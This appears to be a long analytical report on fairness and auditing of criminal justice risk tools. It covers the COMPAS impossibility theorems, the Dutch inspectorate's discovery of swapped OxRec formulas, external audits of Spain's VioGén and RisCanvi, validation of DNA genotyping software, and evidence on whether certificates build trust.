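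They always satisfy this equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

In a group of N, the tool correctly flags TPR × pN people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Now suppose 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend. In both groups, 70% of the people the tool flags reoffend, and it flags 70% of the reoffenders.

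| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 90 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, yet a non-reoffender in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The calculation doesn't depend on how the tool works, so a readable points score would have the same problem as a neural network.

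The agency could equalise the false positive rates only by changing something else. If it flagged 30% of non-reoffenders in group B as well, it would wrongly flag 210 people there instead of 90. A flag would then be right 50% of the time in group B and 70% in group A, and nobody in group A would be better off. If it instead cut group A's rate to 12.9% while keeping flags 70% accurate, it would catch only 150 of that group's 500 reoffenders instead of 350. In Chouldechova's similar calculation for Broward, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of black reoffenders, compared with 28% in ProPublica's data, to match the white false positive rate without changing what the label meant.

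### What the theorems prove

Chouldechova concluded from the equation that whenever two groups have different base rates and a flag has the same predictive value in both, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal, unless the tool's flags are always right. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool missed.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probability scores, without assuming a cut-off between high and low risk. They considered three conditions:

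- In each group, 30% of the people given a risk of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three fairness conditions can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer, so getting rid of risk tools would not remove the conflict, though it would make it harder to measure.

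Researchers have since tried to soften these results. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to equality on several measures at once. That is possible where base rates are similar or prediction is good, but in Broward the base rates were 12 percentage points apart and COMPAS was wrong about a third of the time. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that for a model calibrated over the whole population, the weighted violations of the different fairness conditions add up to an "unfairness budget". An agency that reduces one kind of unfairness in such a model may therefore just increase another.

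*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that the impossibility can be avoided if people change their behaviour in response to the rule, since base rates are then no longer fixed. In principle, an authority could choose a rule that made both error rates and predictive values equal across groups. This seems unlikely to work for scores based largely on age and past convictions, which a defendant can't change.

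### Who should choose the measure

An auditor can calculate every quantity in the equation, but the calculation doesn't show which ones should be equal across races. Suppose a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence. At the Broward error rates, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 2.6 months more than their white counterparts. Someone who objects to that difference will want equal false positive rates, while a judge who wants "high risk" to mean the same thing in every case will want equal predictive values.

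Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be best to let predictive values differ, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. In the United States, explicitly setting cut-offs by race would probably face a constitutional challenge. The Wisconsin court in Loomis accepted a tool that used gender, but courts are generally much more suspicious of official decisions that depend on race.

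Lawmakers or courts should choose the fairness measure, like other audit criteria, before the audit. Otherwise a vendor can pick whichever measure its tool happens to pass. They must also decide what to compare the tool with. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* separates absolute fairness, which it says no institution is likely to achieve, from the best a tool could do with the available data and from an improvement on current practice. A tool could fail the first two tests and still be worth using, as Flores and colleagues argued when they worried that ProPublica's story would lead courts to return to unaided judgement.

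An auditor who uses a long list of measures still has to choose which ones to include. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. If the data on two groups differ, a tool can satisfy every criterion on the list and still treat the groups differently in some way the list omits. So a certifier shouldn't call a tool "fair" without qualification, but could certify that, in a named set of records, the false positive rates of two groups differed by less than a stated amount.

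### What the records leave out

Even an agreed measure can mislead if the records are poor. Auditors want to know who committed another crime, but they usually know only whom the police arrested or a court convicted. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, which means many offenders never appear in the data.

Uneven policing can make two groups appear to reoffend at different rates when they don't. Suppose 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit another crime, and police catch 60% of the offenders in one group and 40% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 24% and 16%. A tool that gives the first group higher scores could appear perfectly calibrated, because the auditor would be checking its predictions against the same skewed arrest records.

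Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this problem to challenge the claim that fairness makes predictions worse. They argue that if a fairer model is worse only at predicting biased arrests, society may have lost nothing it should care about. The argument is persuasive for minor offences, where arrests depend heavily on where police patrol, and less so for crimes such as murder. But they also say that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, which makes it hard to check whether the fairer model predicts offending any better.

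They also claim that COMPAS amplifies the bias in its training data. The evidence for this is weaker, because they treat the Broward records as the training data, but ProPublica assembled those records from the county's files to test a tool that Northpointe had already built.

Auditors also cannot see whether people who were detained would have reoffended if released. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 people rated high risk, and 30 of the 60 reoffend. The tool seems to be right half the time, but the true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 40 would have reoffended, to 70%, if all of them would have. If judges detain one race more readily than another, an auditor could see a racial difference that came from the judges rather than the tool. ProPublica sensibly left time in custody out of its follow-up, but this could not show what people would have done if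 the county had released them.

Small samples are a more ordinary problem. With 100 non-reoffenders in each group and false positive rates of 20% and 25%, the 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points. The real gap could be as large as 17 points, or 7 points in the other direction. The auditor would need about 1,100 non-reoffenders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. Few prison systems have that many records for women from a small minority, so a finding of "no significant difference" for them may mean only that the sample was too small to detect one.

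Very large samples can mislead in the opposite direction, since even trivial differences become statistically significant. An audit is more useful if it reports how large a difference the data can support. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) calculates a minimum size for the difference. For COMPAS, it certifies with 90% confidence a disparity in predictive value of at least 2.51%, while an earlier method could certify only 1.87%. Lawmakers could then say whether a disparity of that size is tolerable.

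### What an audit can still find

An auditor can find many faults without settling the argument over COMPAS, because they count as faults under any definition of fairness. Poor calibration is the clearest example. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men rated high risk in Broward reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with the same rating. A judge who read the rating the same way for both would have been too hard on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it. This problem was easier to fix than the racial disparity ProPublica reported, but it received far less attention.

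An auditor can also check whether a formula does what its owner says. Rudin and colleagues found the apparent mismatch over age without seeing Northpointe's code. They also found people with long criminal records but low scores, possibly because someone had entered the wrong data. They could not be sure because the formula was secret. An auditor with full access could recalculate those scores and find out.

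An audit can detect outdated data in a similar way. If a developer built a tool when 45% of released prisoners reoffended and the rate has since fallen to 36%, the tool's predictions will be too high across most of the scale. An auditor can compare predicted and actual reoffending rates each year and tell the agency when to update the tool.

Proxies for race or poverty take more judgement. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage compared with other people. An auditor can test how closely the answers track race or income, and how much worse the predictions become without them. If the predictions barely change, there is little reason to keep the question. If they get noticeably worse, lawmakers must decide whether the added accuracy justifies scoring people on their poverty. The same issue arises with OxRec, which uses neighbourhood and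 income. Where several formulas predict about equally well, as in the Catalan study, the auditor can also ask why the agency didn't choose one with smaller gaps between groups.

### How judges use the scores

A fair score can still lead to unfair decisions, because judges are free to depart from it. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law increased releases only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. The law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for different trends across the state.

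Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that, among moderate-risk defendants, Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for black people than for similar white people. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this difference, which arose after the tool had produced them.

A judge who departs from a risk score isn't always making a mistake. In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often showed leniency to young defendants whom the sentencing tool rated as high risk. Such leniency may make sentences less effective at preventing crime, but many people think the young deserve less blame, which a risk score doesn't measure.

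Judges seem less successful when they override a tool in the belief that they can predict better. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in a large American city for *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Because outcomes were missing for detained people, they used differences between strict and lenient judges. They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness.

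Some researchers hope to improve decisions by telling people about a tool's fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this with simulated parole decisions that affected no real prisoners. The researchers built the profiles from the Broward data but gave each group the same base rate, which removed the conflict that real parole boards face.

An auditor checking whether decisions are fair needs a record of each score, the judge's decision and the reason for any departure from the recommendation. Courts often don't record that reason, and a judge's later account of it is hard to test, as in Loomis's case.

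## What audits of criminal justice tools have found

The dispute over COMPAS was about what fairness means. Auditors later found a much simpler fault in the Dutch probation service's software for OxRec, which had two formulas swapped and went uncorrected for about seven years. This is perhaps the most serious fault that auditors have found in a risk tool since the COMPAS dispute. Auditors of risk tools in Spain and DNA software in the United States had less access or a vaguer standard to work with, and their findings are harder to interpret.

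### OxRec: inspectors with the source code

In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), a public body that supervises the probation service, published its first investigation of algorithms, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). The probation service used seven algorithms, and the inspectors looked closely at the four that predict reoffending, including OxRec. Officers ran OxRec about 43,500 times a year because every report advising a prosecutor or judge required it. The inspectors spent most of 2025 reading OxRec's source code, design documents and version history. They also studied training material and interviewed managers, software staff and five probation officers.

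The inspectors found three errors in the software:

- It used the formula for prisoners on people who were not prisoners, and the other way round. Prisoners' scores came out too low and other people's too high.
- It treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner. Thanks to the first error, these people got the right formula by accident.
- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in predicting reoffending of any kind, when the published weight was 0.571.

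The version history showed that all three errors dated from 2018, when the service started using OxRec. The wrong drug weight had only a small effect. In a standard Cox regression like OxRec's, it would lower a correct risk of 50% to about 48%, which is still enough to move someone from the high band to the medium one.

The Dutch version also removed two factors from the original Swedish formula incorrectly. The service dropped migrant background to avoid discrimination, and severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because it had no data on it. It should have recalculated all the other weights without these factors. Instead, the Dutch version gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migrant background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. It also treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, so it always underestimates the risk of people who have such an illness.

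### How many people got the wrong score

To estimate the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. They calculated the result for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did it.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
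| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Percentage estimate too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average error when too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error when too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The simulation counts every combination once, so a married woman of 70 with a high income and a drug problem counts as much as a far more typical defendant. About 21% of these combinations would fall in the wrong risk band for general reoffending. The share of actual people in the wrong band could be higher or lower, and the inspectors did not check real cases. Their press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), nevertheless said the service had misjudged the risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", which the simulation doesn't support.

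Even the direction of the errors is uncertain. The inspectors concluded that OxRec mostly underestimated risk, and newspapers repeated this. But three of OxRec's four answers on time spent in prison are for six months or more, and the swap lowered the scores of people in those groups. This probably explains why three-quarters of the simulated estimates for general reoffending were too low. The service also writes reports on suspects who have not been to prison, and the swap raised their scores. If they make up most of its caseload, overestimates may have been more common in practice, and the error may have harmed defendants more than the public.

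### The developer's rebuttal

Seena Fazel, the Oxford psychiatrist who led OxRec's development, answered the inspectors in an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). He said the errors arose when the service built OxRec into its own system without the original developers' involvement. This seems right about the swapped formulas and the drug weight. The inspectors said they were judging how the service used its algorithms, and made no claim about the algorithms' scientific quality.

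Fazel's defence is weaker on the missing facts. According to the inspectorate, the figure of 30.75% came from the developer, and so did the Dutch validation study that left out severe mental illness. Fazel replied that no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have such an illness, so leaving it out could hardly matter. That is fair across the whole caseload, but 3% of 43,500 reports a year is about 1,300, and the score in each of those would be too low because the officer had no way to enter the illness.

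Fazel also denied that OxRec "relies" on old Swedish data, saying his team had revised it for the Netherlands. The team tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, found that it greatly overestimated their risk, and lowered everyone's result in the same way. The weights still come from data on Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. Eleven of the thirteen questions also changed meaning in the Dutch version. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after one's children. OxRec ranked people by risk less accurately in the Netherlands, with an AUC of 0.68, than in Sweden, where it was 0.75.

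Finally, Fazel said the inspectors had overstated the damage. He had simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. His simulation may have improved on the inspectors' by using a more realistic mix of people. But NL Times does not report whether his average let overestimates and underestimates cancel out, which can hide large errors in individual scores. In the inspectors' simulation of general reoffending, the typical estimate was off by about 5 points, but the average error was only about 2 points when overestimates were allowed to offset underestimates.

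### Why publication did not reveal the error

OxRec is about as transparent as a risk tool can be. Its developers published the formulas and every weight in an open-access scientific journal, and the inspectorate credited the probation service for its openness. Each court report also stated the percentage OxRec had produced. A lawyer who knew her client's thirteen answers could have recalculated his score from the article and seen that it didn't match the one in the report. It seems nobody did this, or at least nobody who did got the error corrected.

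Few people had a reason to check the scores. Probation officers could not see the weights in their software, so they could not tell which answers had raised a score. Most lawyers would not think to repeat a Cox regression and would assume that the service had copied the formula correctly. The service should have checked this itself, but it ran too few software tests. Testing the software on one invented prisoner with a known correct score would probably have exposed the swap on the first day.

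Scientific validation did not help either, because Fazel's team tested the formula before the service put it into its own software. In 2020, after a law professor had criticised OxRec, members of parliament asked the responsible minister about it. He answered that research showed its accuracy to be within the expected range, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Antwoord op vragen over twijfels bij het gebruik van een bepaald risicotaxatie-instrument*. That research had tested the formula, which the service had never applied correctly.

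The inspectors found no coding errors in the other three tools, which officers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. They did find that "high" risk means different things in STATIC-99R and OxRec. The threshold in STATIC-99R is a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while in OxRec it is 30% for violence and 50% for reoffending in general. Officers see the STATIC-99R label without the percentage, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same thing in both tools.

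### Neighbourhood, income and the officer's judgement

Professor Gijs van Dijck argued in 2020 that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling because it scores people on their neighbourhood, and some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migrant background. The probation service replied that the Dutch version asks nothing about ethnicity. The minister said the neighbourhood score measured social and economic status. Neither explained why the score couldn't also be a proxy for ethnicity.

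The inspectors applied a test from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use them only under strict conditions, which include showing that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The service had never compared OxRec with and without them. In its defence, it had said that the neighbourhood score usually changed the result by no more than 2%. The inspectors pointed out that a factor with so little effect can hardly improve the predictions much.

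They therefore concluded that the current use of the two factors was unlawful. But they did not compare error rates for people with and without a migrant background, so nobody yet knows how large any disparity is or whether removing the two factors would reduce it.

The inspectors were also worried about how officers used the score. Officers heard in a training podcast that their own judgement without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin. They also heard that they might adjust a judgement of "medium" if OxRec's band was "low" and the percentage was close to the boundary. The software displayed the score immediately before officers gave their conclusion. Officers' conclusions matched OxRec's band in 78% of cases.

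That figure doesn't prove they deferred to it, since two sensible assessments of the same person will often agree. Some of the five officers interviewed said they could depart from the score, but officers also said it counted as much as their own view and sometimes decided a doubtful case. The inspectors found 97 published court judgments that mentioned an OxRec result, so at least some of the scores reached judges.

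### The pause, and what remains unknown

The probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectors' report came out. The government accepted the report's recommendations that day in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Officers would continue to assess risk with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague might check their conclusions. The service had corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and intended to bring OxRec back after verifying all the software.

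The inspectors had warned the service and the ministry in mid-2025. When asked in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* why the pause took so long, the state secretary said that the service first had to prepare new working arrangements (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026). At the usual rate, officers would have run OxRec roughly 25,000 more times between July and the pause, some of them with the formulas still swapped. Even if the service couldn't stop using the tool immediately, it could have told judges much sooner that the scores were wrong.

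The government also says that nobody can establish whether the errors changed any advice or sentence, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's past judgement. That is true, but the service may still be able to identify the people who were put in the wrong band. The inspectors noted that it could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018. If it has kept each person's answers, it could rerun them through the correct formula. Lawyers could then decide whether any of those cases were worth reopening. Ministry officials wrote in *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note from a week before publication, that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial.

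In further answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the state secretary said she knew of no case in which an algorithm had demonstrably led to an unjustly harsh sentence. Nobody has looked for such a case, so this is weak reassurance. She also said the service would remove the neighbourhood and income factors only if it found that they led to unjustified distinctions between people. The government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. Neither that report nor a decision to restart OxRec seems to have appeared by early December.

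### VioGén and RisCanvi: audits from outside

Eticas, an auditing organisation founded in Barcelona, had no such access when it examined two Spanish tools. The first was VioGén, which estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Spanish police have used it since 2007. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and at the time of the audit the software gave one of five ratings, from "unappreciated" (no appreciable risk) to "extreme". The rating determined how much protection the police offered.

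The interior ministry did not give Eticas access to its data, so Eticas audited VioGén from the outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived abuse, and published the results in 2022. The auditors analysed public statistics and interviewed 31 women whose cases had gone through VioGén. Many described problems with the questionnaire, which they often had to answer at a police station soon after an attack. Eticas also found that officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases, and that only about one in seven women who reported violence in 2021 was rated at high enough risk to receive police protection.

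Thirty-one interviews are enough to show that a problem exists and what it is like. If frightened women misunderstand a question, the software will receive wrong answers, however good its formula is, and an engineer who only read the code would miss this. But women who belong to a support network may differ from other women who go to the police, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is.

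The New York Times reported in 2024 that, of 98 women in a judicial review who were killed after VioGén had assessed them, 55 had been rated in the two lowest risk categories. The figures still suggest that the ratings are better than chance. If six in seven women get those low ratings, random ratings in the same proportions would have put about 84 of the 98 there. On these figures, a woman with a higher rating was almost five times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower one. The calculation is rough because the figures cover different years, and police protection may have saved some of the women rated at higher risk. Even so, more than half of these victims were in the groups that got the least help.

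The ministry told the newspaper, correctly, that killings are hard to predict because they are so rare. It also said that VioGén had undoubtedly helped to reduce violence. Repeat attacks did become less common after 2007, but Spain changed much else in those years, so the fall doesn't show what VioGén contributed. In 2025 the ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which removed the "unappreciated" rating. Eticas and others had criticised how many women received that rating, so it's hard to say how much the audit influenced the change.

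In 2024 Eticas published another external audit, this time of RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool used in Catalan prisons. Eticas interviewed prisoners and people who worked in or with the prisons, and compared public data on prisoners and reoffending with the factors that RisCanvi uses. It reported that many prisoners did not know the tool existed, and that many staff neither trusted it nor had training in how it weighted their answers. Eticas also found no clear relationship between the risk factors, prisoners' behaviour and the risk scores, and concluded that RisCanvi might be neither fair nor reliable.

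The findings about knowledge and training are believable, and they matter because a prisoner can't dispute a score he has never heard of. The statistical finding is much weaker. RisCanvi calculates its scores from its risk factors, so the two must be related, and the public data Eticas used may have been too coarse to show how. The Catalan justice department usually defends RisCanvi by saying that it only supports the professionals who make the decisions, but that doesn't answer the complaint that those professionals don't understand it.

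Singh and Castillo, who later obtained individual records, found that the current version of RisCanvi misses most of the people who go on to reoffend but wrongly flags few of the others. Eticas had suspected that the tool was unreliable, but without each person's score and later record it could not have calculated these error rates or discovered that the errors mostly favour the prisoner.

### What DNA software calculates

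American laboratories that test DNA software, by contrast, can run the program as often as they like. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined how well five of these tests met the standard that is supposed to govern them.

Probabilistic genotyping software reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(data if the suspect contributed) / P(data if he did not)

For a mixture of three people's DNA, the program might compare the theory that the DNA came from the suspect and two strangers with the theory that it came from three strangers. A ratio of 1,000 means that the laboratory's data are 1,000 times more probable under the first theory. It does not mean that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to have contributed than not, because that also depends on the other evidence. If the odds that the suspect contributed are 1 to 10,000 based on the other evidence, a ratio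 of 1,000 raises them only to 1 to 10, or about a 9% chance.

Laboratories can check such ratios against a rule. If the program's probabilities are right, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher, and no more than one in a million should get a ratio of a million or higher. If a laboratory compares its test mixtures with 100,000 people who did not contribute to them, it should therefore find at most about 100 ratios of 1,000 or higher. If it finds 500, the program is overstating the evidence against innocent people, at least for mixtures of that kind.

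The kind of mixture matters a great deal, and Jin and colleagues list three of the most important characteristics: how many people contributed, how much DNA there is in total, and how unequal the shares are. The analyst must also tell the program how many contributors to assume, and that estimate can change the result considerably. A laboratory must therefore test the software on its own equipment before using it in casework. This testing helps establish an operational range, meaning the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown acceptable performance.

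A jury may not hear the evidence if a sample falls outside this range. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits the laboratories had set in their own studies. In *U.S. v. Lewis*, the judge admitted some results and excluded others after a similar analysis. The defence can't make this argument if the laboratory never set a limit.

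### Five tests that met the standard

ASB 018, published in 2020, is an American standard for testing probabilistic genotyping software before laboratories use it. The standards body of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences wrote it under rules meant to ensure openness and a balance of interests. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used the program and that it had featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

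Jin and colleagues took five public test reports from laboratories of different sizes and checked each one against the standard's formal requirements. All five could be read as complying. They then worked out what the standard was trying to achieve at each stage of an audit, from choosing what to test to communicating the results, and looked for places where the laboratories fell short. They found gaps at every stage, including these:

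- The standard aims to set limits on the software's use wherever it fails in testing. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits.
- It aims to test the whole process, including the people who run the software. The laboratories mostly measured the software alone.
- It aims to let outsiders evaluate the work. The reports left out details that outsiders would need to check the laboratories' claims.

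The laboratories could do this and still comply because the standard leaves important concepts undefined and in places only requires them to "address" or "consider" something. If a standard requires a laboratory to consider what happens when an analyst misjudges the number of contributors, one laboratory might run 500 mixtures with the wrong number entered and report how often the program implicates an innocent person, while another might write a paragraph saying that analysts receive careful training. Both would comply, so a judge could not tell from compliance alone which laboratory had tested the effect of the error.

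The standard also lists the parts of an audit as separate items, so a laboratory can measure errors under one heading and discuss the software's limits under another without using the errors to set the limits. A better requirement would connect the two. For example, it could make the laboratory state, before testing begins, how many false results it will tolerate, and then exclude every type of sample for which the software exceeds that number. Laboratories want flexibility, with some reason, because their equipment and caseloads differ. This rule would let them choose the number, as long as they published it and kept to it.

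Jin and colleagues examined only five reports and judged the laboratories by what they had written, so some laboratories may have done more testing than they reported. One of the researchers works for Forensic Bioinformatic Services, a company that reviews DNA evidence, often for defence lawyers. The study shows that a laboratory can comply with the standard without finding out when the software's answers become unreliable, but it does not show that the software gives wrong answers.

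Jin and colleagues call these tests audits because each laboratory is assessing a program that another organisation usually developed. But the laboratory has chosen the program and wants to use it, so the tests are closer to an internal review than to a third-party audit. An outside examiner would have less reason to avoid the word "failure", but even an outsider would find it hard to assess compliance with a requirement to "consider" something.

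### What access, authority and a clear standard each contributed

The Dutch inspectors needed the source code to find out why OxRec's scores were wrong and for how long. But anyone with a few people's answers and official scores could have discovered the errors without it, by checking the scores against the published formula. For RisCanvi, the most useful data were records of what prisoners did after release. Auditors who have to negotiate for access might do better to request individual scores, answers and outcomes before asking for code.

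Eticas talked to women who had gone through VioGén and to prisoners scored by RisCanvi. The Dutch inspectors interviewed officials, programmers and experts, but apparently nobody whom OxRec had scored. Talking to those suspects might have shown whether they knew about the score or had ever tried to correct an answer, which a version history doesn't record.

The auditor's authority made the biggest difference to what happened after an audit. The inspectorate could get into the probation service's files and ask for a progress report every six months, and the government had to answer to parliament about its findings. Eticas could publish its findings but could not make anyone act on them. Yet even the inspectorate only recommended that the service fix OxRec quickly or suspend it, and the service took about seven months to do so. The American laboratories had the authority to limit their own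 use of the software but little reason to do so, because each limit would mean cases in which they could not offer a result.

A clear standard mattered most when the auditor had to say that something was wrong. OxRec's published formula gave one correct answer for each set of facts, so nobody disputed that the software was faulty, and the argument with Fazel was only about who was responsible and how much the fault mattered. Discrimination had a legal test but no agreed measurement, and the service was still investigating it after the pause. Under ASB 018, the laboratories could run as many samples as they wanted, but the standard did not define what result would count as a failure.

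## Whether audits and certificates build trust

When the Dutch inspectors revealed that OxRec had used the wrong formulas for years, judges had good reason to trust its scores less. If some judges did, the audit worked. A certificate issued a year earlier might have left judges worse off by raising their trust in scores calculated with the wrong formulas.

In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which depends on the honesty, competence and reliability of whoever is being trusted. She argued that trust benefits the person who gives it only if it is well placed, so auditors should expose untrustworthiness as well as confirm trustworthiness. Audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are, she said, "not worth having".

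On her account, audits give an organisation a reason to behave well, because a bad report will harm it, and give outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. Evidence that serves one purpose may not serve the other. For example, a table of error rates for 40 kinds of DNA mixture might help a laboratory manager but mean nothing to a defendant.

O'Neill also observed that reported trust in British institutions had fallen during the decades when audits multiplied. This is only a correlation, and in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) she doubted that the polls measured much, since people who say they don't trust the police still call them in an emergency. But she added that behaviour is poor evidence of trust when people have no choice. A defendant usually can't opt out of a risk score, so his cooperation with the assessor doesn't mean he trusts the score.

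### Labels and the public

Most experiments on certificates concern consumer products, so their results may not apply to courts. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 Swiss adults whose mix of ages and sexes matched the census. Each person chose an imaginary AI system for medical diagnosis, hiring or loans and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then showed them a real Swiss label with 35 criteria, covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment, and asked them to rate the system again as if it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for these systems, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones such as music recommendations.

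The researchers call the high-stakes effect medium, at about 0.5 standard deviations. That figure divides the average rise by how much the rises varied from person to person. Dividing by the spread of the original ratings instead gives about 0.3. Everyone saw the label, so there was no comparison group, and some people may have given higher ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected. The systems were imaginary, so the survey also can't show whether a label helps people tell a good system from a bad one.

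The researchers also interviewed 12 people, and only two of them understood the fairness criterion as its designers intended. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures would encourage "blind trust". In the survey, 49% wanted a government to award such labels, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a voluntary label also works poorly as a warning, because a system without one may have failed its audit or never been audited.

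Other results are mixed. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites some earlier studies of labels that found no effect and others in which seals on shopping websites increased trust. It also describes a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness above which a label no longer adds to trust. If this holds generally, labels mainly increase trust in less trustworthy systems.

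Surveys about criminal justice rarely ask about audits. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 4,594 American adults, 56% said it was unacceptable to give automated risk scores to people being considered for parole. Pew did not ask whether an independent audit would change their minds. The Swiss evidence suggests an audit might change some, especially if a public body carried it out.

### Police, judges and defendants

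The closest test in policing used explanations instead of certificates. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public with no police experience (*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, 2025). In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose where to send a patrol. They then saw a simulated AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. Some got no explanation of the assistant's choice, and the others got one in text, pictures or both.

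On a scale from −100 to 100, officers who saw text and pictures together rated their trust at 61 on average, compared with 41 for the other officers. With only about three officers in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Among the 180 members of the public, explanations had no detectable effect on stated trust, although people found some of them useful.

No kind of explanation helped the officers or the public judge when to trust the assistant. The researchers had arranged for the assistant to be right in four of the eight rounds and for the notes to be right in five. The public chose correctly about three times and the officers about four, which the officers could have matched by always following the assistant. Half the officers said they reasoned for themselves before looking at the assistant's answer. Mehrotra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Dutch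 police officers followed an AI system's recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement. Officers like these would probably use a certificate as support for a score they already agreed with.

The evidence about judges comes mostly from lawyers and court rulings. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people who work in American public defence, some of whom said that judges and jurors were too ready to believe forensic software. Defence lawyers have an interest in saying so, but they also see more of these hearings than almost anyone else.

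Nobody seems to have tested whether an audit or certificate changes how much defendants trust a risk score. Either one is unlikely to affect trust among the many Catalan prisoners who, according to Eticas, did not know that RisCanvi existed.

### The record of privacy seals

Privacy seals are the best-documented case of certificates that encouraged misplaced trust. TRUSTe charged websites for a seal certifying that they followed its privacy standards, and it told the public that it rechecked them every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, said that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The company agreed to pay $200,000.

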